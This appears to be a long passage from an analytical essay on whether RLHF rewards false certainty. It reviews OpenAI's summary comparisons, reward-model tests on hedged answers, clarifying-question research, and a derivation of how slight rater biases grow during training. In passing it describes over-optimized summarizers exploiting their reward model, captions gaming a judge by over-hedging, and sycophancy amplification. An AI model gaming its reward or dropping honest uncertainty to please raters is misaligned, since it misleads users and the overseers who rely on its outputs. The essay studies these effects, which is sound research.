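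These percentages also combine all kinds of errors, so a judge could score well by catching wrong names and numbers while missing most dropped hedges. Older detectors had a similar weakness, doing little better than chance on circumstantial inferences. Researchers could test for this by removing only the "might" from faithful summaries and counting how often the judge changes its verdict.

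## What OpenAI's summary comparisons rewarded

DeVilling writes that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one, and cites OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). That paper doesn't report this preference and didn't test for it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a similar claim about raters but cites other research. *Relying on the Unreliable* provides some evidence of a bias against hedges, based on counting them in preference data.

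The 64,832 summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI released still bear on the question. They are probably the best-known public record of which summaries people prefer.

### The task and the instructions

The posts came from Reddit, where people often end a long post with a short summary headed "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). For each post, a rater saw two summaries, written by models or by the poster, and marked on a nine-point scale which was better and how confident they were. About two-thirds of the posts were about relationships, so many of them probably centered on something the poster didn't know, such as what a partner was thinking.

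In an earlier OpenAI experiment, Ziegler and colleagues found that labelers rewarded copied sentences. To avoid a repeat, OpenAI paid raters by the hour rather than by the comparison, answered their questions in a chat room, and dismissed the weakest performers. In one set of comparisons, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Copying also didn't increase with preference training. About 46% of the word pairs in the new summarizer's output came from the post, compared with 49% before the training.

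The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, in this order:

1. Essence: it represents the post well.
2. Clarity: it is easy to read and expresses its ideas clearly.
3. Accuracy: it contains the same information as the post.
4. Purpose: it does the same job as the post, such as asking for advice.
5. Concision: it is short and to the point.
6. Style: it sounds like the post.

OpenAI told raters to give more weight to the qualities near the top of its list, but it set no fixed rules for trading one against another. "Dana postponed the launch because the tests failed" does well on clarity and badly on accuracy, and clarity is listed before accuracy, so a rater could choose it by following the instructions. How well it does on essence depends on whether the rater thinks the source is about a delay or about not knowing whether there will be one.

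Before they saw the post, raters read the summaries and wrote down what they took them to mean. OpenAI called these notes "naive interpretations". Someone who already knows the story can supply the right meaning for an ambiguous summary without noticing the ambiguity. Stiennon and colleagues found that the notes revealed such ambiguities.

However, the notes can only reveal ambiguity in the summary. A rater who reads that Dana postponed the launch because the tests failed writes that down and has nothing to flag. With the cautious summary, the same rater might wonder whether the launch is waiting for the results or waiting because of them, and might rate the summary lower for it, although the ambiguity comes from Dana. The notes could still help at the next step, since a rater who has just written "the tests failed" has a specific claim to look for in the source. Stiennon and colleagues don't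 report whether raters used the notes this way.

In a separate task, raters scored single summaries from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. For accuracy, a summary could score no higher than 5 if it included anything the post didn't mention, "no matter how small", and one substantial addition or contradiction lowered the score to 4. To score 7, a summary had to have no misleading implications. The launch summary invented a failure, so it could hardly score above 4.

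No such limit applied to the overall score or to the comparisons used to train the reward model. A rater could notice an unsupported reading, give the summary a lower accuracy score, and still prefer it.

### When accuracy and completeness conflict

One of the published examples comes close to this. A young man has taken a girl out a few times and can't tell whether they are a couple. When he tried to kiss her, she gave him her cheek. In his own TL;DR, he admits that he isn't sure how she feels now, but he also writes, "Feelings were obviously mutual. Took it slow due to exams." The post never establishes that the feelings were mutual, and it mentions exams without giving them as the reason for the slow pace. Like the launch summary, the TL;DR treats two things that happened at the same time as cause and effect.

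| Summary of the dating post | Accuracy | Coverage | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poster's own | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Smaller preference-trained model | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Larger preference-trained model | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| The post's title | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| The post's first two sentences | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The rater saw the problem and gave the summary a 4 for accuracy, but took only one point off its overall score. The rater took off far more when a summary left things out. But the two summaries that were complete and accurate scored highest, so in this case the rater could get a full summary without accepting an unsupported reading.

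Sometimes raters had to choose between an accurate summary and a more complete one. In a post about planning a wedding, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 is anxious about shopping for a dress with her future mother-in-law and is struggling to organize her bridesmaids. One summary covered both problems but added doubts about whether to try on dresses, which she never expresses. The other covered only her worry that she would "turn into a blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. Stiennon and colleagues call the first inaccurate and the second "entirely accurate" but too narrow. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second.

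This is the closest the paper comes to the result DeVilling attributes to it, and it isn't very close. The researchers picked this pair, from ten on which raters had disagreed, because it showed a conflict between accuracy and coverage. The winning summary was more complete but no more confident. The losing, "entirely accurate" summary was itself more certain than the post. The woman wrote that she *didn't know* whether trying on dresses would make her cry, and the summary says she expects it to. The researchers apparently didn't notice this or didn't mind.

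A news example gives more support to the view that raters prefer faithful summaries. An airline removed a family from a flight after their toddler became agitated. The smaller preference-trained model wrote that the incident "was later determined to have been justified", which makes it sound as if someone had investigated. The larger one wrote that the airline "have said the action was justified". The smaller model's summary scored 4 for accuracy and 3 overall, and the larger model's scored 7 and 6. The larger model's summary also gave the family's side, so its higher overall score can't be credited only to attributing the claim to the airline.

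Raters penalized additions elsewhere in the news data too. Stiennon and colleagues were surprised that raters preferred an article's first three sentences to the highlights its own website had published. They looked at 143 judgments and found 20 in which the opening sentences won by at least three points. In 10 of the 20, the highlights contained information that wasn't in the article, and in 13 they omitted a key point. The new information was probably true in many cases, since it came from the news site, but these raters were reading the article and had no way to know that, so they marked it down as invented.

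On average, the preference-trained models scored higher than the supervised ones on all four scales, including accuracy, and the largest gain was in coverage. The larger preference-trained model got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the posters' own summaries. In the three Reddit examples the paper prints with scores, both preference-trained models got 7 for accuracy every time. The supervised model got 7 twice and 5 once, for a summary that described a worker who had been left off the schedule as having a shift in the wrong week.

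*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) later ran an entailment classifier over the summaries that OpenAI had released. The classifier passed 94.6% of the Reddit summaries by OpenAI's larger preference-trained model and 94.1% of those by the paper's own supervised model. On news, it passed 91.5% of OpenAI's summaries and 92.5% of the supervised model's. The two models had different starting points, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of OpenAI's training, but it doesn't suggest that the training did much harm. OpenAI's Reddit summaries were also about a third longer, which gave them more room for mistakes.

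Such high pass rates also limit what a reward model can learn from the comparisons. If about 5.5% of summaries have unsupported content, and the two summaries in a pair are independent, only about one pair in ten contrasts a supported summary with an unsupported one. The true share may be higher, because the comparisons included output from weaker models and classifiers miss many dropped hedges. Even so, most of the raters' choices probably depended on something other than whether the source supported the summary.

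### What the reward model learned

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of two sizes on the comparisons and tested them on pairs in which one summary was supposed to be better. For one test, they had people improve existing summaries with small edits. The larger reward model preferred the improved version 84% of the time, and people who didn't know which version was the edited one preferred it 86% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that the wrong person did the deed, the larger model chose the original 97% of the time. (These figures come from the appendix, and the main text gives slightly different ones.)

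A reward model that is sensitive to who did what to whom might well be sensitive to a missing hedge too. But the editors could improve a summary in any way, and the paper doesn't report a separate result for edits that restored a hedge or removed an unsupported reading.

The reward models were biased toward longer summaries. When an improvement made the summary longer, the larger model scored the improved version higher 89% of the time, as often as people preferred it. When an improvement made the summary shorter, the model scored it higher only 66% of the time, against 76% for people. If a summary settles a point the source leaves open, this bias can favor either the correction or the error, depending on which is longer. Changing "postponed" back to "said it might have to wait" lengthens the launch summary, so the bias would favor the correction. Deleting "because the tests failed" shortens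 it, so the bias would favor keeping the invented failure.

Length also explains part of the apparent success of preference training, because the trained models had learned to write longer summaries. Raters preferred the larger model's summaries to the posters' own about 70% of the time, or about 65% after adjusting for length.

Another test shows that a reward model can favor an unsupported addition that no rater asked for. Posts in one Reddit forum, r/tifu, tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of the posters' summaries. The smaller reward model preferred the version with the invented request about 66% of the time, and the larger one did so about 25% of the time.

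This is probably because so many posts in the training data were requests for advice. Raters were right to reward summaries of those posts for including the question, but the smaller model seems to have learned that any good summary ends with a question. The football summarizer that gave every player a position made much the same mistake, though it learned from examples rather than ratings.

### The effect of too much optimization

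A summarizer trained against a reward model will find its mistakes. To limit this, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the summarizer drifted from its original behavior:

reward = *r* − β log(π/π₀)

Here *r* is the reward model's score for a summary, π is the probability that the model in training would write that summary, and π₀ is the probability that the supervised model would write it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. It was 0.05 in the final models, so a summary that had become 100 times as likely lost about 0.23 points. The average of log(π/π₀) measures how far the summarizer has drifted from the supervised model.

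The researchers used an earlier version of the reward model to train a series of summarizers with weaker and weaker penalties, then asked raters to compare the results with the posters' summaries. With a little optimization, the summaries improved. With more, raters liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher predicted scores went with lower preference among raters.

The final models had drifted by 14 and 18 on this measure. At a drift of 250, the summaries were very strange. One poster had written that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The over-optimized model described a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" taking up the hobby, "citing logistics reasons", with bad effects on his fitness. Other summaries used "stubbornly postponees" for an employee, a person looking for work and a landlord who hadn't repaired a fridge. Several summaries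 mention an attempted compromise that the other side ignored.

The paper prints the posters' own summaries next to these but not the full posts, which may support some of the details. It is hard to believe that they support them all, because the summaries attribute the same stubbornness and the same failed compromise to unrelated people. The model seems to have learned a story that scored well and reused it across posts. Stiennon and colleagues say the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts.

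Raters disliked the output of heavily optimized models, so their preferences can't directly explain that output. A model could produce more unsupported readings after preference training even if raters consistently voted against them, because training optimizes for a reward model that only approximates the raters. The curve doesn't show that this happens at ordinary levels of optimization. Accuracy went up in the final models, which OpenAI kept much closer to their starting point.

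### Ranking what raters preferred

In *DecipherPref*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) tried to work out which qualities led raters to prefer one summary over another, using 5,000 pairs from OpenAI's Reddit data. They defined 37 features, such as "fluent", "long" or "contains two hallucinated facts". They measured length and copying with software, and used GPT-4 to judge the language, split each summary into single facts, and check those facts against the post.

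Hu and colleagues then treated the features as players in a league. If summary A beat summary B, every feature of A beat every feature of B, except that features the two had in common canceled out. In one of their examples, the summaries had seven and eight features left, so a single choice by a rater produced 56 match results. From all these results, they estimated a strength *p* for each feature, where

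P(feature *i* beats feature *j*) = *p*ᵢ/(*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with *p* = exp(*r*). The features' strengths add up to 1, so their average is about 0.027.

| Feature of the summary | Place among 37 | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Same purpose as the post | 1st | 0.074 |
| Unambiguous | 2nd | 0.059 |
| Same style as the post | 3rd | 0.050 |
| Fluent | 4th | 0.043 |
| No hallucinated fact | 7th | 0.038 |
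| One hallucinated fact | Middle | Between 0.017 and 0.032 |
| Two hallucinated facts | 6th from last | 0.014 |
| Three or more hallucinated facts | Last | 0.007 |

By the formula, having no hallucinated facts beats having three or more 85% of the time, and beats having two 73% of the time. Hu and colleagues don't give the strength for one hallucinated fact, but it appears in neither the top ten nor the bottom ten, so having none beats having one between 54% and 69% of the time. Raters clearly penalized summaries with several hallucinated facts, but they seem to have been much more lenient about a single one, which is enough to settle a point the source leaves open.

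The ranking varied with the data. Hu and colleagues also paired summaries that raters had scored individually. In these pairs, "unambiguous" again ranked second for Reddit posts, but it ranked sixth for news, where the longest summaries did best. Having no hallucinated facts ranked tenth for both. Having three or more ranked fifth from last, so it counted against a summary less than faults such as being too short.

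The table's "unambiguous" feature describes a summary's wording. GPT-4 judged it from the summary alone, without seeing the post, and the prompt asked whether the summary expressed its ideas "clearly and unambiguously". "Dana said no decision has been made" would pass, though it leaves the launch as open as the source does, and so would "Dana postponed the launch because the tests failed". Because the feature doesn't distinguish clear uncertainty from false certainty, the fact that it beats "no hallucinated fact" 61% of the time doesn't show that raters prefer summaries that settle open points.

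Hu and colleagues found that unambiguous summaries were more likely to be free of hallucinations, perhaps because better models are better at avoiding both ambiguity and hallucination. Raters therefore usually did not have to choose between clarity and truth, which makes it harder to tell which one they rewarded. The league method adds to the problem because it credits every feature of a winning summary with the win, including any hallucination that the rater disliked or never saw.

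GPT-4's mistakes may also make a single hallucinated fact look less harmful than it was. In a check of 50 summaries, GPT-4 was 89% accurate at detecting hallucinations. If that rate applies to each fact separately, a summary with four facts has a 37% chance of getting at least one wrong label. Many summaries in the "one hallucinated fact" group may then have had none, and some in the "none" group may have had one, which would shrink the measured difference between the groups. Summaries with three or more hallucinated facts are less likely to be put in the wrong group.

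Finally, OpenAI had told the raters to look for purpose, clarity and style as well as accuracy, and Hu and colleagues adapted their questions about language from the same instructions. Clarity ranks above accuracy in both the results and the instructions. Purpose and style ranked higher in the results than in the instructions, so the raters weren't just following the list. But without a second group of raters whose instructions put accuracy first, nobody can tell how much of clarity's lead came from the raters' own preferences and how much from OpenAI's instructions.

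## How raters treat hedged answers and clarifying questions

A model can leave a point open in more ways when it answers a question than when it writes a summary. If a user asks "When does the football season start?", the model could hedge ("Probably September, if you mean American football"), list the readings ("September for American football, August for English soccer"), or ask which game the user means. It could also assume one reading and answer "September".

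### Hedges in the preference data

*Relying on the Unreliable* has the most direct count of hedges in raters' choices. The researchers searched four preference datasets, including OpenAI's summary comparisons, for hedging phrases such as "I'm not sure" and emphatic ones such as "I'm certain".

| Texts containing | Among chosen texts | Among rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| A hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
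| An emphatic phrase | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Hedged and emphatic phrases were both more common in the texts that raters rejected. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. The researchers had expected raters to like emphatic certainty, but concluded instead that raters are biased against hedging.

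That is a narrower claim than DeVilling's, which is that confident assertion earns higher rewards. It also doesn't quite fit Hosking and colleagues' finding that assertive answers got higher marks for quality. But a plain statement can sound confident without emphasis. In another part of the study, 25 people saw obscure questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and said whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on emphatic openings 89% of the time, plain ones 86% of the time and hedged ones less than 10% of the time. So a rater who picks the plain answer over the hedged one is picking the version readers will take as certain, whether or not the rater cares about certainty.

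People can make good use of hedges, too. In a follow-up game, participants gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. When the AI hedged all its wrong answers and none of its right ones, participants made the right choice 97% of the time.

The bias in the datasets is small. If every comparison contributes one chosen and one rejected text, raters chose about 47% of the hedged texts and about 48% of the emphatic ones. Hedges are also rare. At these rates, about nine pairs in ten contain no hedge, assuming that hedges occur independently in the two texts of a pair.

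A count like this can't show that raters disliked the hedge itself. A model that knows less may hedge more, and its answers may be worse for other reasons. Raters also often like long texts, which have more room for hedges, so length could hide part of the penalty. One of the datasets has "synthetic" in its name, so some of the choices may not have come from people. The published rates pool all four datasets, so they don't show the result for summary comparisons alone.

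*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reprints a comparison in which a user asked for the name of South Africa's president. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office years before. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, but it also named the right president, so the caveat may not have been the reason.

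The other comparison, from *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), concerns flavorings for beef patties. The losing reply asked tentatively whether the user wanted a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun spice mix. The winning reply began with "I think you'll find it interesting", mentioned mayonnaise and mustard, and then described mayonnaise as a weapon. It is unclear why the rater preferred it. A search for hedging phrases might count its "I think", although the phrase hedges nothing here.

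### How reward models score a hedge

A reward model allows a cleaner test, because researchers can change only the hedge. *Relying on the Unreliable* used an open reward model that OpenAssistant had trained on the same four datasets. The researchers gave the model questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with responses in 30 common wordings.

Plain responses got an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a plain response would beat an emphatic one 96% of the time and a hedged one 99.7% of the time. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) takes these scores as a sign that the human data are biased against uncertainty.

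The order of the scores partly matches the human choices, but the size of the gap doesn't. The reward model scores plain responses 5.9 higher than hedged ones. If "9% less often" means that hedged texts won between 45% and 48% of their comparisons with plain ones, the human gap is only 0.1 to 0.2 by the same formula.

The test may have exaggerated the penalty. The paper describes the responses as phrases such as "I think it's", so it isn't clear whether the responses scored by the reward model also named a city. The capital of a country is also rarely an open question, so a hedge suggests that the answerer doesn't know an easily checked fact, and a sensible rater would mark it down.

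Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested complete answers. They compared "The answer is …" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …" on four sets of questions, using five reward models. They accept that a plain right answer should beat a hedged right answer. But a hedged right answer should still beat a plain wrong one, and if both answers are wrong, the hedged one should win. In symbols, with *C* for correct, *I* for incorrect and *U* for an added expression of uncertainty, the ideal order is

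*r*(*C*) ≥ *r*(*C* + *U*) ≥ *r*(*I* + *U*) ≥ *r*(*I*).

The reward models picked a right answer over a wrong one less often when the right answer had a hedge, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. One of them, Skywork-Llama-8B, led a public ranking of reward models at the time. It scored the hedged right answer above the plain wrong one only 46% of the time on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and 27% of the time on school mathematics.

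When both versions were wrong, the reward model preferred the plain one more often than the hedged one in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The exception was a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which preferred the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time on one set of general-knowledge questions, so reward models don't necessarily penalize every hedge.

The OpenAssistant model from the earlier study was one of the five, and its accuracy fell the least, by 9.4 points. But it had little accuracy to lose, because even without hedges it picked the right answer only about half the time. The newer and generally better models had larger drops, so the problem evidently didn't go away as reward models improved.

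Fein and colleagues tested reward models, not people, so their results don't show that raters would choose the unhedged wrong answer. A rater who knows the right answer presumably wouldn't. But a model trained on these scores would be rewarded for dropping "I'm not entirely sure" even when it is unsure.

Some developers penalize hedges on purpose. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training models to caption images, in which another model judges the captions' claims. A caption can game such a judge by hedging everything, since it is hard to fault the claim that something is "possibly" a dog. The researchers therefore allow each caption a number of free hedges, depending on its length, and reduce the reward for any beyond that:

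new reward = reward × exp(−0.1 × excess hedges).

One excess hedge reduces the reward by about 10%, and five reduce it by 39%. This penalty is a reasonable way to discourage a model from never committing to an answer. But software counts hedges using a fixed list of words, including "may" and "might", and doesn't adjust the count for whether the picture is blurred or clear.

### Asking instead of guessing

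Models rarely ask what an ambiguous question means. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that, in most cases, models answered more than 95% of the time. Claude models asked for clarification most often, but only for about 5% of ambiguous questions.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that the usual rating task may lead raters to prefer complete answers that presume too much. A rater normally sees a conversation and ranks possible next replies. Suppose the user has asked about the football season, and the rater thinks of American football. The rater might prefer "It starts in September" to "Which football do you mean?" because the first looks like a finished answer, while the question gives no information yet and the rater never sees the better answer it might lead to.

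They offer this as speculation and did not measure it. A simpler explanation is that people do the same. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) studied conversations in which one person told another what to build out of blocks. The builders seldom asked about ambiguous wording and usually acted on one reading. One builder, told to do "the same thing", went ahead and only later discovered that a lot of the work had to be mirrored. A language model given the same conversation began with a clarifying question. A model that learns from human text could learn to guess without any influence from raters.

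The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose is to judge a reply by how the conversation turns out. Each rater answers the clarifying question according to what they had in mind, sees the model's next reply, and judges whether it gives the answer they wanted. A clarifying question then gets the score

(number of raters who end up with the right answer) / (number of raters).

A direct answer is scored in the same way, and wins any tie so that the model doesn't ask needlessly. A clarifying question therefore wins only when the replies help the model answer more raters correctly. Suppose three of five raters mean American football and two mean soccer. A correct answer about American football scores 3/5. A clarifying question scores 5/5 and wins if the model then answers all five raters correctly, but it scores 2/5 and loses if the model gets three of the five follow-up answers wrong.

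The experiment used a language model to play the users, with no human raters. The researchers took real Google queries that several annotators had already answered, and treated each distinct answer as what a different user wanted. They trained three small base models and tested them on 1,960 questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. The F1 score combines the share of wanted answers a system gave with the share of its answers that were right, and 100 is perfect.

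| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, after imitating example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Same, then trained with a single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Same, then trained on two-turn outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Training on outcomes beat training with the single-turn reward model by 4 to 6 points. But the reward model in this comparison only ranked clarifying questions against each other, so the result suggests that single-turn ratings are a poor way to tell useful questions from useless ones. It doesn't show that raters would choose a presumptuous answer over a question, the suspicion that started the project.

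The simulated users knew the target answer, which may also have made clarifying questions look more helpful than they are. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer word for word, but the remaining replies could still give a strong hint. Asking raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 even on questions with only one accepted answer, where there should be little to clarify. The researchers take this as evidence that clarifying questions help in general, but hints may explain some of the gain.

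Another version of the system could choose whether to ask a clarifying question or answer directly. After two-turn training, Llama 2 asked for clarification on 56% of the questions, up from 12%, and its score rose from 21.3 to 24.3. But its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, only slightly more often than random choices made at the same rate (52.1%).

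### What people say about being asked

People seem to like clarifying questions when they know what will follow. In *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023), three crowd workers considered each of 100 ambiguous questions. One of the paper's examples asks about "young Tom Riddle", a character whom different actors play at different ages in the Harry Potter films. The workers compared a system that lists the answers to every reading with one that asks which reading they meant and then answers only that.

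A majority of the three workers preferred the clarifying question in 59 cases and the list in 33, with no majority in the other eight. All three preferred the clarifying question in 23 cases and the list in five. Those five cases all had three or fewer readings, which makes sense, since longer lists are more tedious. Workers who preferred the question called it easy, concise and interactive, while those who preferred the list found it more specific and clearer.

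This result doesn't show whether raters dislike questions, because both options left the point unsettled and nobody could choose a single confident answer. The workers were also told they would get "an answer fitting their intention", which a single-turn rater isn't told. That was optimistic, since the paper's own system scored 40.5 out of 100 at answering after a clarification.

A more recent experiment does include an assistant that assumes what users want. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. For the rest, it recommended a plan straight away, and the researchers filled in the missing preferences at random.

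People who had answered questions were a little more satisfied (5.3 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and felt that the assistant understood them better (5.4 against 4.9). They also accepted 60% of the plans unchanged, compared with 46% in the other group. Each person saw only one kind of assistant, so nobody directly compared being asked a question with having the assistant guess. Still, the results suggest that people who have been through the whole exchange don't resent being asked.

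The study also suggests a problem with using people as two-turn raters. Two of the three plans that each person saw broke a stated requirement. In the smart lock task, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week, and one faulty plan let the user install it themselves, as they wanted, but scheduled delivery in two weeks. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty plans, compared with 39% in the other group. They also spent less time reviewing each plan, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81. Within the group that answered questions, people accepted 60% of the plans whose fault involved something the assistant had asked about, and 43% of the other faulty plans.

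Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether the questions or the better-fitting plans made people less careful. Either way, raters who judge a finished exchange might reward the model for asking and then miss a mistake in the answer. The two-turn experiment avoided this problem because software compared each final answer with the one the simulated user wanted.

### Whose uncertainty it is

Most of this evidence concerns models that are unsure of their own knowledge or of what the user wants. The cautious launch summary instead reports Dana's doubt.

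| What is uncertain | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's knowledge | "I'm not sure, but I think the capital is Nouakchott" | An atlas |
| The user's meaning | "Which football do you mean?" | A reply from the user |
| The source | "Dana said the launch may have to wait" | Dana's decision |

Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, separate uncertainty caused by missing knowledge from uncertainty caused by ambiguity. They point out that a clarifying question is worth asking only when the request is ambiguous and the model would know the answer once the user explained. The request also has to be ambiguous in practice, unlike "She's from Boston," which could refer to Boston, Georgia, but almost never does.

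By that reasoning, asking the reader a question wouldn't help with the launch, because the reader doesn't know either. The summarizer can only report that the point is open. A rater can reasonably mark down "I'm not sure" in an answer about a capital city, since a better answer exists and another model may have given it. A good rater shouldn't mark down the hedge in a launch summary, because the source contains no better answer and the summarizer could remove the hedge only by making something up.

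Even rating instructions that reward honesty can miss this difference. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a template that rates whether a response's confidence fits its correctness and counts any answer without a hedge as confident. This works for questions with a settled answer, such as the name of a capital city. But if Dana does postpone the launch a week later, a rater who checks the news will find "Dana postponed the launch" both confident and correct, although the source never supported it.

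Gaertig and Simmons's participants did distinguish an unsure adviser from uncertain advice. *Relying on the Unreliable* gives slight evidence that people may not do the same with an AI's answers. In its reliance test, participants relied on answers 4% of the time whether they opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" or "It's not entirely clear, maybe it's", so moving the doubt from the speaker to the facts made no difference. But both openings contain "maybe", and participants were deciding whether to trust an answer, not which answer was better written. Looking the answer up would be sensible after either opening.

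The findings that depend only on wording are the most likely to carry over to summaries. "May" and "might" can express either the model's doubt or Dana's, and a reward model that has learned to score them lower could do so in both cases. Researchers could easily adapt Fein and colleagues' method to check this by giving reward models the launch source, asking how the tests went, and comparing the scores for "The source doesn't say" and "They failed". Giving raters the same pair would show whether people make a distinction that the reward models don't.

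## Whether preference training strengthens the tendency

A slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in a model. In the datasets behind *Relying on the Unreliable*, raters chose plain texts over hedged ones in perhaps 52% to 55% of comparisons, a difference that is hard to notice without counting. Preference training scores a model's outputs many thousands of times, so a small reward for the same feature adds up. The size of the effect depends on the raters and on how heavily the developer penalizes the model for changing.

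### From a preference to a habit

Suppose a model can write only two summaries of the launch source. One is the unsupported "Dana postponed the launch because the tests failed", with reward *r*U, and the other is the cautious version, with reward *r*C. Before preference training, the model writes the unsupported one with probability *q*₀. As in OpenAI's summary experiment, the developer subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and *b* is the weight of that penalty (OpenAI's β). The ideal trained model then uses whatever probability *q* makes this total as large as possible:

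*q r*U + (1 − *q*) *r*C − *b*[*q* log(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀))].

The first two terms are the average reward and the rest is the penalty. At the maximum, a tiny change in *q* makes no difference, so the derivative is zero:

*r*U − *r*C = *b*[log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) − log(*q*₀/(1 − *q*₀))].

The fraction *q*/(1 − *q*) is the odds of the unsupported summary, so

new odds = old odds × exp((*r*U − *r*C)/*b*).

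The same rule holds for any number of summaries. Each summary's old probability is multiplied by exp(*r*/*b*), and the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

The raters come in through the Bradley–Terry formula. If they choose the unsupported summary with probability *p*, the difference in rewards is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which gives

new odds = old odds × (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/*b*).

Suppose the model produces the unsupported summary 20% of the time before training, which is odds of 0.25, and raters choose it 55% of the time. Then *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1.22. With *b* = 1, training raises the odds to 0.31, or a rate of about 23%. With *b* = 0.1, the exponent is 10, so training multiplies the odds by 7.4 and the rate rises to 65%.

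| Raters choose the unsupported reading | Rate after training, *b* = 1 | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 23% | 65% | 93% |
| 51% | 21% | 27% | 36% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 23% | 7% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |

These are illustrations rather than forecasts. The 20% starting rate and the 55% are invented. The 23% is how often raters in Subbiah and colleagues' experiment preferred the original sentence to its rewrite.

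Preference training makes the unsupported reading more common if raters lean even slightly toward it, and rarer if they lean against it. A lighter penalty makes this change larger but doesn't reverse it.

### If only some raters notice

Real raters differ. Suppose those who notice the unsupported reading choose it 23% of the time and those who don't notice choose it 60% of the time. If a share *d* notice, then

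*p* = 0.60(1 − *d*) + 0.23*d*.

This falls below 50% once *d* passes 0.10/0.37, or about 27%. Training strengthens the unsupported reading when *d* is below that share and suppresses it when *d* is above. The earlier version of this formula assumed that raters who don't notice choose the settled summary 55% of the time, which put the turning point at about one in six. The turning point therefore depends heavily on how often these raters prefer the settled summary, and nobody has measured that.

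The result could depend heavily on which raters a developer hires. In StorySumm, Mechanical Turk workers noticed roughly 10% of unfaithful summaries and Upwork freelancers roughly 43%, which would make *p* about 56% and 44%, respectively. If two developers trained the same model with *b* = 0.1, one using raters like the Mechanical Turk workers and the other using raters like the freelancers, unsupported readings would end up in 76% of the first model's summaries and 2% of the second's.

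The derivation leaves out a good deal:

- It allows two summaries per source, differing only in the open point. Real summaries also differ in length, coverage and style, and raters may care more about those.
- It assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' choices exactly. A real one learns from a limited number of comparisons, and OpenAI's over-optimized summaries showed how badly it can misjudge unfamiliar text.
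- It assumes that training finds the best possible balance of reward and penalty, separately for every source. Real training stops sooner and adjusts one model for all sources at once.

These gaps matter because developers use light penalties. OpenAI's final summarizers used a *b* of 0.05. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used 0.02 for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following models built from GPT-3. Labelers liked the outputs best when *b* was around 0.01 to 0.02 and disliked them at 0 and at 2. With *b* = 0.02 and *p* = 55%, the formula gives an unsupported rate of 99.98%.

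Nothing like that happened with OpenAI's summaries, since Roit and colleagues' classifier failed only about 5% of the larger model's Reddit summaries. The penalty would have allowed it, because moving from 20% to 93% takes only about 1.3 units of drift, and the final summarizers had drifted by 14 and 18. Perhaps those raters voted against unsupported readings more often than for them, or so few comparisons depended on such readings that the reward model learned almost nothing about them.

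### Which unsupported readings survive

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same ideal model to study a different habit. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference training with a reward model.) Sycophancy here means agreeing with a false belief that the user has expressed. Their main theorem covers any behavior, though, so it also applies to unsupported readings. If *g* is 1 for an output with the behavior and 0 for one without it, then

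new rate − old rate = Cov(*g*, exp(*r*/*b*)) / E[exp(*r*/*b*)],

where the covariance and the average are over the starting model's outputs. Training makes the behavior more common exactly when the outputs that show it also tend to have a high exp(*r*/*b*).

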